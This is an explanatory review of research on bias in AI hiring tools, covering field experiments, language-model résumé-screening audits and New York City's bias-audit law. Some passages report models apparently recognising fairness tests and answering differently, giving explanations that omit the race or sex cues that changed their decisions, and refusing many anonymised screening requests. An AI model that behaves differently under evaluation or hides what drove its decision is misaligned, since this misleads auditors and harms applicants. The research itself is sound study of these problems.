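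*How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*, a summary by the hiring-software vendor Sapia, describes the second experiment, which tested the evaluators. In it, 500 people who worked in technology rated the applications. Those who saw each applicant's sex but no AI score chose significantly more men than women. Those who saw both, and those who saw neither, chose equal numbers of men and women. The AI score therefore removed the preference for men, but so did hiding the applicant's sex, which needs no AI.

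A larger experiment had more mixed results. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three kinds of real technology job in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview at that stage. Recorded interviews reduced the continuation rate by 45 percentage points and live ones reduced it by 17 points, though the live group had only 94 people. Recorded interviews also put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one.

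Since only about 40% completed a recorded interview, a 5.1-point gap means an impact ratio of roughly 0.88. A vendor's check of its scores would miss this gap, because people who drop out never receive a score. The result is compatible with the 2024 finding, because the earlier experiment varied who did the assessing and this comparison varied the form of the interview.

Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews. The AI gave women and under-represented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher scores than the recruiters did, and gave men, white applicants and Asian applicants lower ones. On a shortlist based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher than on one based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of minority candidates was over 7 points higher.

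Higher scores for women could reflect a bias in their favour, so Avery and colleagues checked who had found work a year later and how senior the jobs were. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as the recruiters' scores or measures based on the CV. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended too much on the first answer. This is the best evidence so far that a commercial tool can judge interviews more accurately than recruiters and more favourably to under-represented groups. However, the outcomes depended partly on other employers, who may also have been biased.

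### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, recruiters decided whom to hire after reviewing the interview and a standardised test. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and the recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions, had built the voice agent itself.

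AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. When applicants had a choice, nearly four in five picked the AI, as eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported. But technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews.

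Because people made every decision, the experiment cannot show whether software judges applicants more fairly. It suggests the AI agent drew out more useful information. The main results are also averages over all applicants, so they could hide worse results for a group the agent understood poorly.

Across two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed their final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. More information may also explain this result, since the résumé screeners had no interview to consider. The experiments therefore don't compare human and machine judgement of the same evidence.

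### Where recruiters did better

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found the opposite pattern on a real recruitment platform. It compared candidate lists produced by recruiters searching a CV database, by AI matching, and by the two combined. The recruiters' lists were fairer to men and women than those from AI alone, and were fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. Fairer lists do not necessarily contain better workers.

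Recruiters may check hiring software very little, though employers often have them review its choices in the hope of getting the best of both. In Cowgill's experiment, excluding applicants who had withdrawn, screeners agreed with 60% of the model's picks when they judged independently and 85% when they knew its choice. This did no harm there because the screeners' own ratings added nothing to the model's predictions. It would matter if the model were biased, and Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied that case in the laboratory in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better algorithm can lead recruiters to check even less because they have less reason to stay attentive. To test this, he hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés.

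### Which charges of bias the tests answer

The field tests count most against the claim that a model trained on biased decisions must be at least as biased as the people who made them. Cowgill's model is a counterexample, if his account of who benefited is right. But the ordinary model in "Hiring as Exploration" selected less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did, as Rieke and Bogen had warned in 2018. Whether software improves on recruiters depends on its design and on the group of applicants.

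The measures of success can also be biased. Passing an interview depends on the interviewers. Length of service depends partly on how a firm treats its staff, so people from a group that faces hostility at work will look like bad hires. The employers may also be unrepresentative, since a firm that expects its tool to do badly is unlikely to invite researchers in. Most of the jobs were in technology, professional services or call-centre work.

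All of these experiments began with people who had already applied, so they do not address the evidence that Facebook shows job adverts to some groups more than others. They report results by sex and race, but not for deaf applicants whose words the software cannot transcribe. They also measured success for one employer at a time, or for employers with separate applicants, so they could not measure the repeated rejections that Bommasani and colleagues found among applicants to companies sharing one vendor.

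## Language models that screen résumés

The models in those field tests learned from employers' own records. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is already trained on general text, so a firm can use one to screen résumés without any hiring records. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues suspect that many small companies and government agencies use such models without adapting them to hiring, though business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

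### Two ways to screen

One method compares numerical representations. A model turns the job description and each résumé into an embedding, a list of numbers like those that "Bias in Bios" used for single words. Software then ranks applicants by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

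Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. The job's embedding is (4, 3, 0) and a résumé's is (4, 2, 1), which gives a similarity of 0.96. If a different name at the top changes the résumé's embedding to (4, 2, 2), the similarity falls to 0.90, although the qualifications are the same. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and an auditor can't simply pick out the one that encodes the name.

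*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an early study of this method, found that embedding models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. These percentages count the tests that showed a preference and do not measure the size of the disadvantage. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analysed the data partly to describe how severe the consequences would be.

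In later work on ranking, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that formatting edits could move candidates about as far as a change of name. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, tested an embedding ranker on 100 invented candidates for five jobs, adding signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability. Changes in scores and the shortlist stayed within the limits the team had set. Two other measures, of rank changes and ranking quality, gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral résumés. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, and the team presented the test as an illustration of its method.

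The other way to screen is to give a chat model the job advert, the résumé and written instructions, called a prompt, and ask for a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer. Most recent audits test this method.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

The June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues is the largest comparison of models by race. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of profiles for each. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. In the yes-or-no prompt, they told the model to act as a hiring manager and gave it the employer, job title, location and date of the advert, but no list of requirements.

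| Model | "Yes" rate for white names minus rate for Black names (percentage points) | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b | Slightly negative | Yes |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | Possibly |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | Possibly |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | No |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | No |
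| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | No |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | No |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names about as much as the large US employers that Kline, Rose and Walters tested. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names. The two gaps marked "possibly" are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing fourteen models.

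Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%

McNemar's test asks whether chance could produce such an uneven split. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

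The gap between groups can be small even when many individual decisions change. Llama-3.1-8B's decisions differed within 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its 3.01-point gap implies that it favored the Black candidate in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white candidate in about 1,460. Many of the differences probably reflect sensitivity to individual names, regardless of the race they suggest. Even this gap, the largest in the audit, would fail the four-fifths rule only if the model selected fewer than about 15% of Black candidates.

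The results by sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma-4-31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The other two showed no clear gap.

The audit contains only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the claim that the direction reversed depends heavily on that model's results. Gao and colleagues also required one-word answers and switched off the reasoning that GPT-5 models can do before they answer. An employer who supplies a full job description and asks for a reasoned score may get different results.

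### Other evidence on race, sex and age

The results of other audits are more consistent for sex than for race. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men with comparable qualifications, though the differences were only 1% to 2%. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on 70 professions, and nearly all the models favoured women.

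Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found the same preference for women in Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial posts. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score each under male and female names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names. Female names also raised scores for fit with Japanese workplace culture, which suggests that the models were not simply reproducing local attitudes. The preference was clear in four of the models and uncertain in Llama 3.3 70B.

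When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified candidates, white men had the lowest selection rates overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that education may matter too.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing versions of ten open models from before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for a vacancy, shown in both orders, across 76 occupations. Post-training moved the average result towards Black applicants and women by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, but two models accounted for nearly all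 the change by race. Gemma 3 went from a 7.1-point preference for white applicants to almost none, and Granite 4 changed by a similar amount. Post-training may therefore explain the reversal in some model families and not others.

The change by age was more consistent. Post-training made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose applicants whose graduation dates put them over 45, compared with those under 35, and eight of the ten models moved in this direction. After post-training, the penalty for older applicants ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points, which an audit that varied only names would have missed.

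Bone and colleagues also counted applicants whom at least nine of the ten models chose less than half the time. Post-training raised their share from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had an independent 50% chance of favouring an applicant, the share would be about 1%. Most of the increase probably came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one firm's model is therefore more likely than a younger one to be rejected elsewhere, even if the firms use different vendors.

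### Realistic prompts and changes inside the model

Telling the model to ignore race and sex may not prevent bias. In Japan, such an instruction reduced the preference for women by only about 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that similar instructions worked in simple prompts but failed when the prompts included ordinary details about the employer.

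Researchers tested information technology résumés under different names, using four versions of the instruction. With simple prompts, the differences in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap in favor of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

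Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and never mentioned either in its explanations.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model itself. As a model processes text, it represents each word as a list of numbers called an activation. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then changed each activation v to

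v′ = v − (v · u − m) × u

where m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 1 and 5, m is 3, and the formula sets every applicant's value along that direction to 3. Everything at right angles to it stays the same. They did the same for sex.

The method reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The directions came from an invented dataset but also worked on real résumés, so the method does not seem to depend on the wording of one prompt. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have. The tests also lacked detailed job descriptions.

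### What anonymised résumés still reveal

An employer can instead delete names from résumés before the model screens them. Hoffstedde and colleagues did this with an automatic filter, and nearly all of the preference for women disappeared. This was bound to happen in their experiment because the résumés were identical except for the names. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which the filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

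Real résumés contain clues to race besides names. When Karvonen and Marks used alumni groups instead of names to signal race, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured how much of this information remains when a résumé omits the obvious fields. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a final section on community work, activities and interests. Clues in this section, ranging from explicit to faint, suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. All the résumés listed English as the only language, because earlier researchers had attributed most of the leakage to the languages listed.

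Models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall and 100% when the clues were explicit. With faint clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. An employer could delete the whole section, but that would also remove any relevant experience in it.

A model that can infer an applicant's background may not use it when assessing a résumé. When Chen and Xiao asked models to score résumés for suitability out of 100, any difference common to the minority groups was under 0.13 points. Their yes-or-no shortlisting test was less informative because every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted everyone.

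### Order, ties and forced choices

Some of the disagreement between audits comes from differences in their prompts. The same models that gave Chen and Xiao almost equal scores appeared severely biased when they had to choose between two résumés. The minority groups' selection rate fell to 0.39 times the Anglo rate, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When the prompt allowed ties, the disparity vanished, and seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

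If two candidates are compared 100 times, a ratio of 0.39 means that one wins 72 times and the other 28. A preference too weak to change anyone's score can produce this result if it decides every near-tie. Chen and Xiao attribute the ratio to the test's format and to a tendency to choose whichever résumé came first. It is not a valid measure of how differently the models rate the groups. But if an employer's software also doesn't allow ties, applicants could face a real disparity.

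The order of the résumés can create an apparent bias by itself. Suppose a model always chooses the first résumé, and an auditor happens to put the white candidate first in 60 of 100 pairs. The model will select 40% of the Black candidates and 60% of the white candidates, a ratio of 0.67, even though it ignored the names. Auditors can prevent this by testing every pair in both orders.

The direction of the order effect also varies. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that four open models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer using either model could reject the better candidate because of the order of the résumés.

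Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared the formats directly by giving five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same applications under different names and asking for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four. They did this for hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out gaps as large as most of those Gao and colleagues found. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any difference between groups.

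The models also seemed to detect obvious tests. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked later what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on the mixed-quality applications for their ranking results, which still showed no clear racial gap.

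The researchers also caught their own mistake. In a side test of different wordings, Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower, but the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. When the researchers compared matching applications, the difference fell to 0.01. Their study used only twelve applications for each type of decision, so it provides little evidence about unusual careers. It suggests that large racial gaps found in some older audits may not apply to newer models.

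### A preference for AI-written applications

Applicants use language models too, which may create a bias unrelated to names. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the preference is independent of the candidate's quality, so an applicant's choice of writing tool could help or hurt them. The preference could also harm a protected group if access to the favoured tools differs by income or age, but that would need separate evidence.

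Castleman and colleagues had Claude and Gemini models write résumés, then tested whether models from both families could pick the better candidate. Neither family was consistently more accurate on the résumés it had written. The test measured accuracy, however, and a model could still give higher scores to résumés written in its own style.

The possibility that a model favors its own writing style complicates audits that use AI-written résumés, as many now do. Yashwant and colleagues recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to judge them. In a paired test where only the name changes, any preference for the writing style should affect both candidates equally.

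### Whether models pick the better candidate

A model could treat every group alike and still choose badly. Castleman and colleagues tested validity without records of job performance by creating pairs in which one candidate was better qualified. They started with a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The model could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

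| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification changed | Better candidate chosen, three changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% to 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% to 90% | 98% to 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% to 88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% to 59% | 86% to 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% to 50% | 76% to 88% |

The ranges show results for résumés written by the two models. Most errors were refusals to choose, which are less harmful than choosing the worse candidate if a person then reviews the case. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points on average when the researchers used anonymised real résumés. These pairs are also easier than most hiring decisions, in which each candidate usually has strengths the other lacks.

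Screening results also depend on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but its yes-or-no answers shortlisted both versions every time. Scores generally reflected such changes better, but each model used the scale differently. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer that changed models but kept the same cut-off could reject many more people.

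### Audits of late-2026 models

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are among the newest models with a published hiring audit. The models scored 572 résumés for eleven jobs, first without and then with a line stating or implying the candidate's sex, ethnicity or region of origin. Neither model showed a statistically significant difference between groups in scores or ranks.

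Part of the reason may be that the scores were too unstable to reveal a small bias. The researchers ran the unchanged résumés seven times and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score. A typical run missed about 30% of the top five by average score with GPT-6 Luna and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol, so the places of roughly one or two people out of five depended on which run the employer used. Repeating the assessment and averaging the scores would reduce this instability but cost more.

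Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers without writing text. One, JEV, was far more consistent, which made small differences between groups detectable. The largest was 0.37 points out of 100, in favour of candidates described as African over those described as North American. The other, Laya, gave identical scores every time but was barely better than chance at identifying suitable candidates.

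The GPT-6 models did only moderately well at that task. Given one résumé labelled suitable for a job and one labelled unsuitable, GPT-6 Luna would score the suitable one higher about 65% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the cut-off the researchers chose, GPT-6.1 Sol rejected 54% of the suitable candidates. These results are much worse than those Castleman and colleagues reported for older models, probably because the suitable and unsuitable candidates in this test differed less obviously. The labels came from a public dataset and may contain errors.

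### Recruiters who follow biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human reviewers would correct a biased system. In the experiment, 528 people screened equally qualified candidates of different races for a range of jobs, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled which race the system favoured and how strongly.

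Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of each race at similar rates. When the system favoured a group, people also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. This happened whether the system favoured white or non-white candidates, so a recruiter could adopt the older models' preference for white names or the newer models' preference for Black ones. The participants were not professional recruiters choosing their own colleagues, and such recruiters might take more care. But some participants followed biased recommendations even when they thought the advice was poor.

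## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Pymetrics volunteered for its audit in 2020, but New York City has since made audits compulsory for some hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has compared the tools' results by sex and race within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

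### Tools, auditors and notices

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight, even if another firm has to audit the same software.

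The auditor must not have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, so the auditor still has the incentive that worried Brookings, the hope of future business.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also say when it began using the tool.

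Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, by post or email, in the job advert or on the website. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It must also include instructions for requesting another selection process or an accommodation, "if available". Employers do not have to offer another process, so an applicant who objects to the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

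*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Applicants cannot sue under this law.

### The two formulas

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

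Many tools only produce a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the city replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample:

impact ratio = scoring rate of a group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The auditor makes these calculations for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women. The Pymetrics audit had left out these combinations. The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report that group's numbers.

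Using the median makes scores from different tools comparable, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 5% ÷ 15%, or 0.33. The law does not require anyone to calculate this second ratio.

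### What the audit does not cover

The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not have detected the lower selection rates for older applicants that Bone and colleagues found in language models, or the problem that the deaf applicant at Intuit alleged. It also does not test whether the tool predicts job performance, so an employer can comply without any evidence that it does.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In this example, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups are tiny (12 and 16 people), but the audit would be equally valid under the law if they were large. An employer that published it could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, although other anti-discrimination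 laws would still apply.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

Many employers have too few applicants for a reliable audit, so the rule lets them pool data with other users of the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it can also hide a disparity that exists at every employer in the pool, as in this invented example:

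| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 182 of 500 (36.4%) | 1.00 |

Each employer selects women at 0.70 times the rate of men. In the pooled data, however, women have the higher selection rate, and only the men's ratio, 0.77, is below 0.8. The reversal occurs because most of the women applied to employer A, which selects a far larger share of its applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

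An auditor who knew which employer each record came from could avoid the error. If women had passed at the men's rate at each employer, 240 would have passed at A and 20 at B, for a total of 260. The actual number was 182, which gives a ratio of 0.70. The city's rule does not require this calculation or separate results by employer. The rule also allows an employer to pool different jobs, which can hide disparities, as Bommasani and colleagues found in the Pymetrics records.

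### Few audits and no way to interpret silence

Four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students searched as a jobseeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. Most of the employers were in the sample because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

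The lack of a published audit does not prove a violation, so the study cannot show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software. It might use the software but give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or at least believe it does. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit where nobody could find it, sent its notices by email, or withheld a bad result. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which applies to a given employer. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

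Employers' explanations did not settle whether the law applied to them. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said it did not. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Other employers publish an audit without conceding that they have to. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026), for instance, uses 95,715 records of the firm's own applicants, but PwC reserves the right to argue that the law does not cover its use of the tool.

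Employers also have a reason to hide poor results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination claim, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones.

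### What the published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) present the largest collection of audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other 59% had no clear pattern.

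Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386 in their smaller collection. Much of the difference between that result and the 53% figure comes from counting ratios instead of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3.5% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one such ratio. Some low ratios are bound to occur by chance in the smallest groups, so the 53% figure does not measure the share of tools that discriminate.

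Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

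DCWP's example of a résumé-screening audit shows how wide these limits can be. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. According to a note, the sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. Under the extreme assumption that all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, with the white selection rate held constant. If Black applicants were instead as common among the 250 as among the others, there would be about 38 of them, and the ratio would be 0.77 if the tool had rejected them all.

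In the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. These worst-case figures show that the audits cannot rule out a disparity, but they do not show that one exists.

Some audits had little connection to the employer that published them. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had no bearing on how the tool treats people. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that published the report. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to repeat results from the same analyses.

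Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The city's formula divides each group's rate by that of the best-performing group, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

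Auditors have seen some of the same faults. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to produce these audits for the firm Eticas. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list data requirements, the groups covered and the choice of metrics among the law's problems.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had relied mainly on complaints and received very few, perhaps partly because complaints were not getting through. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises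 Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the posting of results. One company may account for several of these. The sample came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so it cannot be used to estimate how many other employers should have published one.

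The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter because applicants can seldom tell when an employer has failed to audit its software.

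DCWP has gained more capacity since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools, but most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so hiring audits may not be the department's priority. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

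### Testing duties elsewhere

Most other jurisdictions have not copied New York's requirement to publish impact ratios. Yashwant and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. The Act places the main testing duties on the vendor, whereas New York places them on the employer. The vendor must examine its training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and test the system before selling it. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and the vendor can generally carry out the assessment itself. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

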